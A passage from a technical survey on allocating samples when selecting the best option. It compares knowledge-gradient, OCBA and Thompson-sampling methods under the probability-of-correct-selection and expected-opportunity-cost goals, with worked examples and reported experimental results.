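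D's expected utility is 8, and D is better than R only if both scores are 10, which has probability 0.16. The decision-maker therefore favours R under either goal. If a measurement shows that one score is 10, D's expected utility rises to 14 and its probability of being better rises to 0.4, but R is still the choice under both goals. If the measurement shows a score of 0, D cannot be better than R. No single measurement can change the choice, so the one-step method values each measurement at zero. Yet measuring both scores would raise the expected utility of the choice by 0.16 × 4 = 0.64, and PCS from 0.84 to 1.

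The measurement has no value for PCS, even though it could make the decision-maker more confident in R. A score of 0 would raise R's probability of being best from 0.84 to 1, but a score of 10 would lower it to 0.6. The average, weighted by the probability of each score, is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.84, the same as now.

This holds in general, because average posterior beliefs always equal current beliefs. Write b for the option with the highest score now, p(w) for the probability of reading w, and score_b(w) for b's score after that reading. Then

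Σ p(w) · score_b(w) = score_b.

For expected utility, p(w) times b's posterior mean after reading w is the sum, over every possible utility u, of u times the probability that b is worth u and the reading is w. Summing over all readings gives the sum of u times the probability that b is worth u, which is b's current expected utility. The same argument works for PCS if the utility is replaced with a number that is 1 if b is best and 0 otherwise.

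The value of a measurement can therefore be rewritten:

value = Σ p(w) · max_h score_h(w) − score_b

= Σ p(w) · [max_h score_h(w) − score_b(w)].

The bracketed expression is the new favourite's lead over the old one after reading w. It can't be negative, and it is zero whenever b would still have the highest score. So the value of a measurement is zero exactly when no possible reading would make another option strictly better than the current choice. The proof applies to both goals.

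If every available measurement has a value of zero, the method gives no reason to prefer any of them. A computer program that breaks the tie by always taking the first measurement on its list may keep repeating one that provides no new information and never try the others.

A single measurement can have no value for one goal but some value for the other. Suppose a standard treatment is known to work for 70% of patients, and a new treatment's success rate has a uniform prior. If the new treatment works for one patient, its posterior mean rises to 0.67, which is still below 0.70, so testing one patient has no value for expected utility. But that success would raise the new treatment's probability of being better to 0.51, so the test increases expected PCS by 0.01.

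The opposite can happen with a skewed option. Suppose one option is certain to be worth 50, and another is worth 100 with probability 0.3 and 20 otherwise. A test is equally likely to raise that probability to 0.4 or lower it to 0.2. An increase to 0.4 would raise the uncertain option's expected utility from 44 to 52 and change the choice, so the test is worth 1 unit of expected utility. The test doesn't improve PCS, because the uncertain option would probably still be the worse one after either result.

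### Small values and many options

*Finite-time Analysis for the Knowledge-Gradient Policy* (2016) notes that the method is guaranteed to find the best option as the number of samples goes to infinity. That result is for normal posteriors, where a large enough reading could always change the choice, so an informative sample always has some value. But that value can be so small that it is of little practical use. In the earlier example, three options had sample means of 61, 58 and 58, each from 50 samples with a standard deviation of 10. By the formula above, one more sample of any option is worth about 5 × 10⁻⁵⁴ units of expected utility. Fifty more samples of one of the weaker options are worth about 0.0004, which is far more than fifty times as much, and learning its utility exactly is worth about 0.009.

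Economists know this pattern from a 1984 result by Radner and Stiglitz. *Another look at the Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* describes it as increasing marginal returns to information over some range, and gives more general conditions under which it occurs. In *Paradoxes in learning and the marginal value of information*, Frazier and Powell show that, as a result, when selecting among many identical options, it is often better to ignore some than to divide the samples equally among all of them.

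For example, suppose 100 options have true utilities with independent normal priors, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The decision-maker can take 100 samples, each with measurement noise of standard deviation 10. Sampling every option once leads to a choice with an expected utility of about 0.25, while sampling only ten options, ten times each, leads to about 0.46. Sampling every option does worse because one sample gives very little information about an option.

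One remedy is to calculate the value of a batch of samples of the same option, divide it by the number of samples, and choose the option with the highest average value per sample. This helps when the readings are noisy. It would not help with options R and D, because measuring the same score repeatedly reveals nothing new, and the decision-maker has to measure two different scores. In that case, the calculation must include combinations of measurements, or the decision-maker must measure everything at least once before using the one-step method.

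### Herrmann and Mehta's experiment

Herrmann and Mehta tested the one-step method under both goals, with and without such a preliminary round. They used two sets of twenty problems, one with twelve options and three attributes and the other with nine options and four attributes. Each run had 180 samples, enough to measure all 36 option-attribute pairs five times, and they ran each procedure 200 times per set.

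Each of the six procedures first spread a different number of samples evenly over the pairs (0, 36, 72, 108, 144 or all 180), and the one-step method allocated the rest. Herrmann and Mehta call the procedure sequential when the one-step method allocates every sample, uniform when it allocates none, and hybrid in between. They tested all six under each goal, using two ways to combine an option's attributes into a value, a weighted sum and a root mean square. The root mean square rewards an option for very high scores on single attributes.

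They also repeated everything for a risk-averse decision-maker. Risk aversion makes no difference to the choice under PCS, so the risk-averse PCS runs nearly duplicated the risk-neutral ones, with the same number of correct selections in most cases. The table below therefore covers only the risk-neutral runs. Each figure pools 800 runs across the two sets of problems and the two value functions. Opportunity cost is on a utility scale from 0 to 1.

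| Samples spread evenly first | Correct selections out of 800, expected-utility version | Correct selections out of 800, PCS version | Average opportunity cost, expected-utility version | Average opportunity cost, PCS version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (sequential) | 573 | 601 | 0.0083 | 0.0086 |
| 36 | 648 | 642 | 0.0039 | 0.0041 |
| 72 | 672 | 664 | 0.0025 | 0.0026 |
| 108 | 675 | 663 | 0.0022 | 0.0023 |
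| 144 | 661 | 656 | 0.0024 | 0.0024 |
| 180 (uniform) | 585 | 572 | 0.0058 | 0.0062 |

Under either goal, the hybrid procedures did clearly better than the other two kinds. Spreading 108 samples evenly and planning the last 72 led to a correct choice in 83% to 84% of runs, compared with 72% to 75% for planning every sample with the one-step method. The average opportunity cost was almost three quarters lower.

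The sequential procedures did worse because they left many pairs unmeasured. On average they measured only 20.7 to 28.8 of the 36 pairs. Herrmann and Mehta report that these procedures often made better choices than the others early in a run, but then kept measuring the same pair and choosing the same option. The zero-value trap probably explains this. With twelve options and three attributes each, a neglected option can easily need good results on two attributes to overtake the favourite.

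The hybrid procedures also ended up repeating the same measurement, but by then they had some information about every pair. They also gave more samples to the strong options. In the problems with twelve options, the hybrid that began with 36 evenly split samples gave 18%, 15% and 11% of the samples to the three best options and 6% or 7% to each of the three worst. An even split would have given each option about 8%.

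Neither version did consistently better on the measure that matched its goal. The risk-neutral results allow 20 direct comparisons, excluding the uniform procedures, which take the same samples under both goals. The PCS version made more correct selections in seven comparisons, fewer in eleven and the same number in two. The expected-utility version had a lower average opportunity cost in nine, a higher one in nine and the same in two.

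The biggest differences were between the two sequential procedures. In three of the four combinations of problem set and value function, the PCS version made more correct selections and had a lower opportunity cost. In the fourth, which had nine options and used the root mean square, it did worse on both measures, with 128 correct selections out of 200 against 134 and an average opportunity cost of 0.0180 against 0.0114. If the goals had conflicted, as in the example with S, X and Y, each version should have done better on its own measure and worse on the other. The differences seem more likely to come from how soon each version got stuck.

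The uniform procedures differ only in their selection rules. With twelve options and the weighted sum, choosing by expected utility was right in 142 of 200 runs, and choosing by the probability of being best was right in 130. Chance could explain this gap, and the tie-breaking rule described earlier may also have contributed, since ties are common with the weighted sum. In the other three combinations, the two rules differed by at most three correct choices.

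Two features of the experiment limit what it can reveal about the goals. One is that the beliefs given to the procedures did not match the way the researchers generated the problems. The procedures started with uniform priors and treated an option's attributes as independent. But Herrmann and Mehta linked the true scores. For each problem they picked one attribute and set it by the formula

x_h = 1 − Σ dⱼ · xⱼ^α,

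where the other attributes xⱼ were random numbers between 0 and 1, the weights dⱼ added up to 1, and α was a random number from 1 to 3. An option that scored well on the other attributes therefore scored badly on this one. A low reading on one attribute was often a sign of a high score elsewhere, and the procedures could not take this into account. The linked attribute also tended to be higher than the prior implied. If α is 2, for example, its average is two thirds instead of one half.

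If the prior is correct, an ideal policy for PCS has the highest average PCS of all policies, and an ideal policy for expected utility has the lowest average opportunity cost. These guarantees don't hold if the prior is wrong, and they don't apply to the one-step method even with a correct prior, because it is not an ideal policy. A wrong prior is realistic, since decision-makers seldom have accurate ones, but it makes it harder to tell whether a result is due to the goal or to the mistaken beliefs.

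The other limitation is that Herrmann and Mehta tested for statistical significance only between each procedure and the uniform procedure with the same goal, not between the two goals. With twelve options, every hybrid made significantly more correct selections than its uniform counterpart. The sequential PCS procedure did so in three of four cases and the sequential expected-utility procedure in none, but the PCS procedure's uniform counterpart was sometimes easier to beat. With nine options, the hybrids' advantage in correct selections was significant in only two cases, both for the same procedure. In the pooled table, the two goals never differ by more than 28 runs out of 800, which could easily be due to chance.

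### Approximate scores for PCS

Some procedures avoid the trap by replacing the exact probability of being best with an approximation. Yang and colleagues keep the one-step method for normal samples but use the PCS reward instead of the chosen option's mean. They approximate the probability that a given rival is better than the current leader by

exp(−g² / 2V),

where g is the gap between their posterior means and V is the sum of their posterior variances. Adding this up over all the rivals gives an approximate probability of a wrong choice. The score of a sample is the amount by which it is expected to reduce this sum, on the assumption that the leader stays the same.

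An exact calculation on that assumption would always give zero, because the leader's average probability of being best after the sample equals its current probability. Yang and colleagues' score is positive because their forecast of the next reading includes measurement noise but omits the decision-maker's uncertainty about the option's true utility. Their procedure is therefore not an exact one-step policy for PCS, and this approximation keeps it from getting stuck.

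Yang and colleagues compared their procedure with the standard knowledge gradient, which uses expected utility, on seven problems with two sample sizes each. Their procedure chose the wrong option less often in all fourteen comparisons. In one problem with ten options, its error rate after 5,000 samples was 3%, against 14% for the standard method. In a dose-finding problem based on a trial of the arthritis drug secukinumab, the error rates were 29% and 40% after 1,200 samples, and 1% and 3% after 13,000. Each figure comes from only 100 runs, so several of the smaller differences could be due to chance. Yang and colleagues attribute the standard method's errors to taking too few samples of the leading option. They did not report opportunity costs, so it is unclear whether their procedure also gave a higher expected utility.

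Peng and colleagues use another approximation. Their score for the current beliefs is the smallest value of g²/V among the leader's rivals, which measures how clearly the leader is ahead of its closest competitor. To look one step ahead, they assume that the next reading will equal the value the decision-maker expects. The posterior means then stay the same and only the variance shrinks, so sampling the leader always improves the score.

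They compared this policy with the standard knowledge gradient and with equal allocation, on problems with ten options and true utilities drawn from the prior. Every procedure chose the option with the highest posterior mean, so only the allocation of samples differed. Each result is an average over 100,000 runs. When the differences between options were large compared with the noise, the knowledge gradient had almost the same PCS as the policy designed for PCS, and both had much higher PCS than equal allocation. Allocating 400 samples took about 7 seconds with the knowledge gradient and 1.1 seconds with the policy designed for PCS.

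The results were different when the options were nearly equal. In one test, the noise had a standard deviation of 1, while the true utilities had a standard deviation of 0.02 for one option and 0.01 for the other nine. The knowledge gradient did only slightly better than equal allocation. A version of Peng and colleagues' policy that also accounted for the correlation between the leader's comparisons with its different rivals did much better. When the spread of the true utilities was four times as large, the knowledge gradient was clearly better than equal allocation but still worse than this policy. In these tests, allocating samples by expected utility reduced PCS only slightly when the options were easy to tell apart, and more when they were not.

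## Dividing a fixed sampling budget among the options

A decision-maker with a fixed budget can work out what share of it each option should get, instead of choosing one sample at a time. The best-known method for this is optimal computing budget allocation (OCBA), which Chun-Hung Chen and colleagues published in 2000 for simulation experiments. They designed it to maximise the probability of correct selection (PCS), and later researchers adapted it to expected opportunity cost (EOC).

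### Shares for the probability of correct selection

Imagine a planner who knows the true utilities and has to divide N samples on behalf of someone who doesn't know them and will choose the option with the highest sample mean. Option b, the leader, is truly the best, and rival i is worse by a gap of δᵢ. One sample of option i has a standard deviation of σᵢ, and the option gets nᵢ samples. The difference between the leader's sample mean and rival i's then has a variance of

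sᵢ² = σᵢ²/nᵢ + σ_b²/n_b,

and the rival comes out ahead with probability Φ(−δᵢ/sᵢ). The final choice is wrong if any rival comes out ahead, so the Bonferroni bound gives

PICS ≤ Σ Φ(−δᵢ/sᵢ).

OCBA minimises this sum, because the exact probability of incorrect selection (PICS) has no simple formula. In the best plan, one more sample of any option would reduce the sum by the same amount. For rival i, that amount is

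φ(δᵢ/sᵢ) · δᵢ/(2sᵢ³) · σᵢ²/nᵢ².

A sample of a rival improves only that rival's comparison with the leader, but a sample of the leader improves every comparison. Its effect is therefore a sum over all the rivals, with σ_b²/n_b² in place of σᵢ²/nᵢ². Setting the effects equal gives the leader's allocation:

n_b = σ_b · √(Σ nᵢ²/σᵢ²).

The rivals' allocations require two approximations. When the budget is large, the factor φ(δᵢ/sᵢ) changes much faster than the others, so the effects can be equal only if δᵢ/sᵢ is about the same for every rival. If the leader also gets many more samples than any rival, sᵢ² is close to σᵢ²/nᵢ, and so

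nᵢ/nⱼ = (σᵢ/δᵢ)² / (σⱼ/δⱼ)².

A rival that is twice as noisy gets four times as many samples, as does one that is half as far behind.

Suppose three options have equal noise, and the rivals are 1 and 2 units behind the leader. For every sample the near rival gets, the distant rival gets ¼ and the leader gets √(1 + 1/16) ≈ 1.03. The leader therefore gets about 45% of the budget, the near rival 44% and the distant rival 11%.

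Here the leader gets barely more samples than the near rival, so the second approximation is poor. Without it, the shares are 47%, 46% and 7%. Li and Gao (2022), in *Convergence Rate Analysis for Optimal Computing Budget Allocation Algorithms*, compare procedures based on the two versions. They report that the simpler version can do as well or better with few samples, while the more exact one may do better with a large enough budget.

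A real decision-maker doesn't know the gaps. The usual method is to sample every option a few times, calculate the shares as if the sample means were the true utilities, take the next sample from the option furthest below its share, and recalculate.

### Small budgets

The formulas for the shares do not contain N, but the best shares depend on it. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Budget-Adaptive Allocation Rule for Optimal Computing Budget Allocation*, searched for the shares that gave the highest PCS in the example with gaps of 1 and 2, using a noise standard deviation of 6.

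| Total samples | Leader | Near rival | Distant rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 35% | 55% |
| 50 | 32% | 36% | 32% |
| 200 | 40% | 36.5% | 23.5% |
| 500 | 43.6% | 39.6% | 16.8% |

With 20 samples, the best plan gives the leader only two. Unless an option is far ahead of its several rivals, it is more likely to have the highest sample mean when its own mean is very noisy than when it is precise. So when there is too little data to identify the leader reliably, sampling it less and its rivals more increases its chance of coming first. The gain over an equal split is small, since both plans have a PCS of about 0.52. Using the 45%, 44% and 11% shares with 20 samples would reduce PCS to about 0.47.

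Cao and colleagues derive an allocation rule that depends on the size of the budget. It gives fewer samples than OCBA to rivals that are hard to distinguish from the leader and more to those that are easy to distinguish, and this difference disappears as the budget grows.

### Shares for expected opportunity cost

Choosing rival i by mistake costs δᵢ, so the planner's bound for EOC is

EOC ≤ Σ δᵢ · Φ(−δᵢ/sᵢ).

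Each rival's term is now multiplied by its gap. The formula for the leader's allocation stays the same, but the planner gives distant rivals more samples than before, because choosing one of them would mean a larger loss. The table shows the shares that minimise each bound in the same example.

| Goal and total samples | Leader | Near rival | Distant rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCS, 500 | 43.7% | 40.8% | 15.5% |
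| EOC, 500 | 42.8% | 38.6% | 18.5% |
| PCS, 5,000 | 46.5% | 45.8% | 7.7% |
| EOC, 5,000 | 46.3% | 45.6% | 8.0% |

Switching the goal from probability of correct selection to expected utility moves about 3% of a 500-sample budget to the distant rival, but only about 0.3% of a 5,000-sample budget. The share shrinks because the extra factor δᵢ stays the same as the budget grows, while the error probabilities it multiplies fall exponentially.

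A decision-maker who doesn't know the gaps can use the posterior instead. If the leader's posterior mean is dᵢ above rival i's, and the difference in their utilities has a posterior standard deviation of sᵢ, the expected loss from choosing the leader over that rival alone is

sᵢ · [φ(zᵢ) − zᵢ · Φ(−zᵢ)], where zᵢ = dᵢ/sᵢ.

The OCBA-EOC procedure of He and colleagues adds up these losses over all the rivals. For each option, it then calculates how much the total would fall if a few more samples reduced the variance of that option's sample mean but left the mean unchanged. It gives the next samples to the option with the largest fall.

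### A near tie and a distant rival

Chick and Inoue proposed another way to allocate samples under either goal in 2001, which Branke and colleagues restate. Each rival gets a weight γᵢ, the leader's weight is the sum of the rivals' weights, and each option's target number of samples is proportional to σᵢ√γᵢ. When the noise variances are known, the weights are:

- for 0-1 loss, γᵢ = zᵢ · φ(zᵢ)/sᵢ²;
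- for linear loss, which is another name for opportunity cost, γᵢ = φ(zᵢ)/sᵢ.

Each weight is proportional to how fast the loss against that rival falls as the variance sᵢ² shrinks. If the variances must be estimated, a Student t density replaces the normal density φ, and the linear-loss weight gets a correction factor.

Suppose three options are equally noisy. One rival's posterior mean is 0.1 below the leader's and the other's is 2 below, and both differences have a posterior standard deviation of 1.

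| | Leader | Near tie (0.1 behind) | Distant rival (2 behind) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0-1 weight | 0.148 | 0.040 | 0.108 |
| Linear-loss weight | 0.451 | 0.397 | 0.054 |
| Target share, 0-1 loss | 42% | 22% | 36% |
| Target share, linear loss | 44% | 41% | 15% |
| Target share, OCBA for PCS | 49.9% | 49.9% | 0.1% |

The 0-1 rule and OCBA are both designed to increase PCS, but the 0-1 rule gives the near rival fewer samples than the distant rival, while OCBA gives the near rival 400 times as many as the distant one. The 0-1 weight depends on the immediate benefit of more precision, which is slightly larger for the distant rival. Halving the variance would lower the distant rival's probability of being better than the leader from 0.023 to 0.002, and the near rival's from 0.460 to 0.444. If a rival's posterior mean equaled the leader's, its 0-1 weight would be zero, because reducing the variance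 would leave the probability at one half.

The OCBA formula assumes a budget so large that the distant rival is almost certain to be ruled out. Nearly all the remaining risk of error then comes from the near tie, so nearly all the samples go to the options in it. The 0-1 weights also shift toward the near tie as data accumulate. In this example, about 50% more samples of every option would be enough to give the near tie the larger weight, if the posterior means stayed the same.

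The linear-loss rule favours the near tie from the start. Halving the variance would reduce the expected loss against the near rival from 0.35 to 0.23, whereas the expected loss against the distant rival is already below 0.01. In the previous example, the planner gave the near rival fewer samples under EOC than under PCS because the planner knew that this rival was only slightly worse, so the loss from choosing it would be small. Here, only the estimates are close. The true difference could easily be a whole unit in either direction, and a wrong choice would then lose that much.

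### How the two versions of OCBA compare

A study by He and colleagues used five problems to compare optimal computing budget allocation (OCBA) for the probability of correct selection with their version of OCBA for expected opportunity cost, Chick and Inoue's two rules, and an equal split of the budget. In each problem, the best option was the one with the lowest mean.

- Problem 1 had ten options with means from 1 to 10 and a noise standard deviation of 6.
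- Problem 2 had the same means, but the noise standard deviation rose from 1 for the best option to 100 for the worst.
- Problem 3 reversed this, so the best option was the noisiest.
- Problem 4 had one option that was better than nine equal rivals by 1 unit, with a noise standard deviation of 5.
- Problem 5 was a choice between five inventory policies.

They ran most procedures 100,000 times on each of the first four problems and 10,000 times on the fifth. The table gives the number of samples each procedure needed to reach a target.

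| Problem and target | Equal split | OCBA for PCS | OCBA-EOC | Linear-loss rule | 0-1 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: PCS of 99% | 3,930 | 990 | 1,060 | 1,020 | 1,280 |
| 1: EOC of 0.015 | 3,420 | 990 | 930 | 910 | 1,180 |
| 2: PCS of 99% | over 5,000 | 2,150 | 1,920 | 2,060 | 4,120 |
| 2: EOC of 0.065 | over 5,000 | 2,300 | 1,920 | 1,900 | 4,210 |
| 3: PCS of 80% | over 50,000 | 38,350 | 37,040 | 39,120 | over 50,000 |
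| 3: EOC of 0.22 | over 50,000 | 38,310 | 36,840 | 38,330 | over 50,000 |
| 4: PCS of 99% | 4,450 | 2,890 | 3,020 | 2,970 | 3,720 |
| 4: EOC of 0.01 | 4,450 | 2,890 | 3,010 | 2,970 | 3,710 |
| 5: PCS of 99% | 160 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 110 |
| 5: EOC of 0.001 | over 500 | 190 | 180 | 180 | 190 |

In problem 1, each version of OCBA needed about 6% or 7% fewer samples than the other to reach the target for its own goal. In problems 2 and 3, OCBA-EOC reached both the EOC and PCS targets sooner. In problem 4, every mistake loses exactly 1 unit, so the two goals are the same, and the difference of about 4% between the versions must come from their approximations.

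The PCS version from He and colleagues uses the formulas for the shares, while OCBA-EOC allocates samples to get the largest immediate improvement. Some of OCBA-EOC's advantage in problems 2 and 3 may therefore come from its method rather than its goal. In any case, the two versions differed by at most about 17%, whereas an equal split needed about four times as many samples as OCBA to reach the PCS target in problem 1.

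In problem 2, the 0-1 rule did well while the probability of correct selection (PCS) was still low, but it needed twice as many samples as the linear-loss rule to reach a PCS of 99%. He et al. attribute this to an extra approximation in the 0-1 rule's derivation.

### Error exponents

Glynn and Juneja (2004), in *A Large Deviations Perspective on Ordinal Optimization*, developed a theory of how fast the probability of a wrong choice falls when the budget is large. If each option gets a fixed share wᵢ of N samples, PICS shrinks roughly as exp(−Γ·N), where Γ is called the error exponent. For normal samples,

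Γ = min over rivals i of δᵢ² / [2(σᵢ²/wᵢ + σ_b²/w_b)].

Only the smallest of these values matters in the long run, because the probability of losing to any other rival becomes negligible in comparison. The best shares make the values equal for all rivals. This equality is the more exact version of the OCBA condition.

The theory also covers samples that are not normal. Each option has a rate function Iᵢ(x), such that the probability of n samples averaging close to x shrinks roughly as exp(−n·Iᵢ(x)). For a rival to overtake the leader, their sample means have to meet between their true means. The exponent for that rival is the lowest value of w_b·I_b(x) + wᵢ·Iᵢ(x) over all meeting points x.

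In the example with gaps of 1 and 2 and a noise standard deviation of 1, an equal split has an exponent of 0.083. The 45%, 44% and 11% split has an exponent of 0.111, and the best split (47%, 46% and 7%) has an exponent of 0.117. In the long run, an equal split therefore needs about 40% more samples than the best split to reach the same PICS.

The best shares for PCS are also the best for EOC in the long run. EOC is the sum of each gap multiplied by the probability of choosing that rival, so

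δ_min · PICS ≤ EOC ≤ δ_max · PICS,

where δ_min and δ_max are the smallest and largest gaps. In the example, EOC is always between one and two times PICS. The gaps do not change as samples accumulate, so both measures shrink at the same exponential rate. Gao, Chen and Shi (2017), in *A new budget allocation framework for the expected opportunity cost*, show that the two allocation problems are equivalent in the limit, and suggest that this partly explains why procedures for the two goals perform so similarly.

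In *On the Convergence Rates of Expected Improvement Methods*, Ryzhov (2016) studied methods that value a sample by how much it could improve on the best utility found so far. The paper found that, when the noise variances are known, versions of these methods end up giving each option nearly the same share of the budget as OCBA does, although they were not designed to maximise PCS.

The length of "the long run" depends on the smallest gap between options. Suppose the two best options differ by 0.01 and the noise standard deviation is 6. Identifying the better one with 95% probability would take almost two million samples of each, yet choosing between them by coin toss would lose only 0.005 units of utility on average. Someone maximizing PCS could have a reason to take those nearly four million samples, but they are worth at most 0.005 units to someone maximizing expected utility.

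The exponents above assume that the noise variances are known or that a planner has fixed the shares in advance. *Optimal Simulation Budget Allocation Under Unknown Sampling Variance* (Du, Ryzhov and Gao, 2025) derives the shares that are best for the posterior probability of a correct choice when the decision-maker must also learn the variances. Unknown variances make a distant rival harder to rule out, because its low readings might come from an option with a high utility and a lot of noise. The paper's formula replaces x², the squared distance between two utilities measured in noise standard deviations, with ln(1 + x²), which grows much more slowly. If the leader's utility were known exactly and the noise standard deviation were 1, a rival 2 units behind would need 43% as many samples as a rival 1 unit behind, compared with 25% if the variances were known.

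### When following the ideal shares fails

Many procedures estimate the ideal shares from the data and steer their sampling towards them. Researchers have often proved that the actual shares converge to the ideal ones, but *Large Deviations in Ranking and Selection* (Li and Wan, 2026) proves that this often does not make PICS fall exponentially. For normal samples with unknown variances, any procedure that finds the best option in the limit and tracks the ideal shares in every such problem has an error exponent of zero, meaning that its PICS falls to zero more slowly than any exponential. The result holds for any number of options and any selection rule.

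Unlucky early samples can mislead a procedure that follows the OCBA formula. Suppose a weak option's first few readings happen to be high and very close together, so it looks like an excellent option with almost no noise. The formula gives a leader with little noise only a small share of the samples, so the procedure spends most of its budget elsewhere and is slow to correct the mistake.

Li and Wan turn this into a proof by comparing the real problem with an imaginary one in which the rival is the best option and has a tiny noise standard deviation s. In the example with gaps of 1 and 2 and a noise standard deviation of 1, suppose the near rival's imaginary utility is just above the leader's. Its ideal share of the budget in the imaginary problem is at most s, and each reading of it provides, on average, about ln(1/s) units of evidence that the problem is the imaginary one. The exponent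 in the real problem cannot exceed the share times the evidence per reading, s·ln(1/s), which is 0.046 when s is 0.01 and 0.007 when s is 0.001. This bound holds however small s is, so the exponent must be zero.

Whether exponential decay is possible depends on the kind of data and on ties between the rivals. The table shows when some procedure that tracks the ideal shares can achieve it.

| Samples | Two options | Three or more, all different | Three or more, with two rivals tied |
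|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, known variances | Possible | Possible | Impossible |
| Normal, unknown variances | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |
| Exponential | Possible | Impossible | Impossible |
| Success or failure | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |

Tied rivals cause a problem even when the variances are known. If the true leader's first readings are unusually low, the two tied rivals look best. Because they are very hard to separate, the ideal shares give them almost the whole budget, and the procedure hardly ever samples the true leader again.

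These results seem to conflict with Li and Gao, who conclude that OCBA procedures reach the best possible exponential rate for both PCS and EOC when the variances are known. Their calculation appears to treat the shares a procedure eventually reaches as if they had been fixed from the start. But the error rate over repeated runs also includes rare runs in which misleading early data distort the sampling, and as the budget grows, these runs account for most of the mistakes. For fixed gaps, EOC has the same exponent as PICS, so switching the goal from PCS to EOC doesn't avoid the problem.

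The remedy is to reserve part of the budget for equal sampling. Wu and Zhou had shown in 2018 that starting with an equal split of a fixed fraction of the budget restores exponential decay for OCBA. Li and Wan prove that the combination also has a higher exponent than equal sampling alone when there are at least three options. If k options have equal noise and the procedure tracks the ideal shares with a small fraction λ of the budget, the exponent is about

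[1 + (k/2 − 1)·λ] × the exponent of an equal split.

In the runs most likely to end in a mistake, the leader and its closest rival look almost tied, so tracking gives each of them about half of the remaining samples, compared with 1/k under an equal split. With ten options, tracking with 5% of the budget would raise the exponent by about 20%, if 5% is small enough for the formula to apply. How small the tracking share λ has to be depends on the true utilities, which the decision-maker doesn't know.

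Larger fractions also worked in Li and Wan's simulations, which used three normal options with means of 1, 0 and −0.5 and unknown variances of 0.5. When procedures tracked the ideal shares after only two initial samples of each option, their estimated exponents fell close to zero as the budget grew to 2,400 samples. When they spent half the budget on equal sampling first, the exponent at 2,400 samples was about 0.21, compared with about 0.17 for equal sampling alone and 0.22 for a planner who knew the true utilities.

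With an exponent of 0.17, PICS is far below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ at 2,400 samples, so the difference between 0.17 and 0.21 has no practical importance at that budget. The collapse of pure tracking is more worrying, because its errors come from unlucky early samples, and further sampling corrects them only slowly. Li and Wan acknowledge that such procedures have often done well in tests with ordinary budgets, and leave the explanation to future work.

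### Limits for any procedure

No procedure can match the planner's exponent in every problem, even if it doesn't try to track the ideal shares. Goldberger (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification*, proves this for three or more options and a wide class of distributions, including normal samples with known variance and success-or-failure samples. With K options, every procedure has at least one problem in which its exponent is at most

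1 / (1 + ln(K)/8)

times the planner's. For normal samples with a variance of 1, Goldberger proves a stronger limit, which works out at 85% of the planner's exponent for three options and 55% for ten. In the worst case with ten options, a procedure therefore needs about 1.8 times as many samples as the planner in the long run.

The proof starts with data that are compatible with several problems. In one, separating options 1 and 2 requires many samples of both. In each of the others, a different option is the best, and discovering this requires many samples of that option. A decision-maker who doesn't know which problem is the real one has to divide the budget among them, while the planner can concentrate on the samples that the real problem requires. The planner has no advantage, however, when there are two normal options with known variances, because the best split is then proportional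 to their noise standard deviations, whatever their true utilities.

### Choosing several options

Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *A Simple and General Approach to top-k Selection*, developed an EOC method for choosing the best m options instead of only one, for example when a company can fund three of twenty projects. They compare every option with a single threshold q instead of comparing options in pairs:

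EOC ≤ Σ over chosen options of E[max(q − uᵢ, 0)] + Σ over the rest of E[max(uᵢ − q, 0)].

The bound adds up each chosen option's expected shortfall below the threshold q and each rejected option's expected excess above it. It is tightest when the expected number of options above q equals m. For m = 1, this value of q is the threshold that Menet and colleagues use to approximate the probability of being best.

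In the earlier example of ten options with identical normal posteriors, the true EOC is 1.5 posterior standard deviations. The threshold bound is 1.8 and the pairwise sum is 5.1. The pairwise sum can be the tighter bound when one option is clearly ahead. For three options with posterior means of 61, 58 and 58 and standard deviations of 1.41, the pairwise sum is 0.12 and the threshold bound is 0.29.

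The threshold bound is also easy to minimise, because each option's term depends only on that option's samples. Before each round, the procedure estimates how a batch of samples would change each posterior, then chooses the batch that reduces the bound the most. The batch can be any size, which is useful in a clinical trial that must assign new patients before earlier patients' results arrive.

Goldberger and Rudi prove that the posterior EOC and the posterior probability of a wrong choice both fall exponentially, at no less than half the best possible rate. In the long run, the method therefore needs at most about twice as many samples as an ideal one. This doesn't contradict the limits on error exponents, because those limits apply to PICS over repeated runs, including the rare runs that go badly wrong, while this result applies to the posterior from one run.

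In Goldberger and Rudi's simulations, the method was competitive with the best existing procedure in each setting and often better, and it clearly outperformed existing methods when samples came in batches. They report that methods that do well on EOC in simulations also tend to do well on PCS.

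## Randomised sampling based on the probability of being best

A decision-maker can randomly pick the next option to sample, giving better odds to options that are more likely to be best, instead of calculating an ideal share of the budget for each option. The simplest such rule, Thompson sampling, dates from 1933. If options A, B and C have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 of being best, Thompson sampling picks them with those same probabilities. A computer can do this without calculating the probabilities, by drawing one possible set of true utilities from the posterior and sampling the option with the highest utility in that draw.

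### Rewards during sampling and the final choice

Thompson sampling works well when the outcome of every sample matters. *Pure Exploration in Finitely-Armed and Continuous-Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008) contrasts a trial for a severe disease, where every patient's outcome counts, with tests of a new face cream, where the company cares only about the cream it will sell. The aim in the disease trial is to keep cumulative regret low, which is the total utility lost by sampling options other than the best. Thompson sampling does this by moving quickly to the apparent leader. The number of samples it takes from inferior options grows only as ln n, where n is the total number of samples, and no policy that works well on every problem can make that number grow more slowly.

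Thompson sampling makes the final choice less reliable because it samples the other options so rarely. Russo (2018), in *Simple Bayesian Algorithms for Best-Arm Identification*, points out that once one option has a 0.95 probability of being best, only about one sample in twenty goes to the others combined, so raising that probability above 0.99 takes a long time. In a simulation with five options whose success rates ran from 10% to 50%, Thompson sampling needed over 60% more samples than one of Russo's alternatives to reach a probability of 0.95, and over 250% more to reach 0.99.

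Bubeck and colleagues prove that every policy faces this conflict. Suppose a policy's cumulative regret after n samples is at most a constant times ε(n) on every problem. Then for any three or more options with different success rates below 100%, there is some order of listing them for which

EOC ≥ (δ_min/2) · exp(−D · ε(n)),

where δ_min is the gap between the best two options and D is a constant. The order matters because a policy that always picks the first option on the list will sometimes be right by luck. If ε(n) is ln n, the right-hand side is proportional to n⁻ᴰ, so the expected opportunity cost (EOC) cannot fall exponentially.

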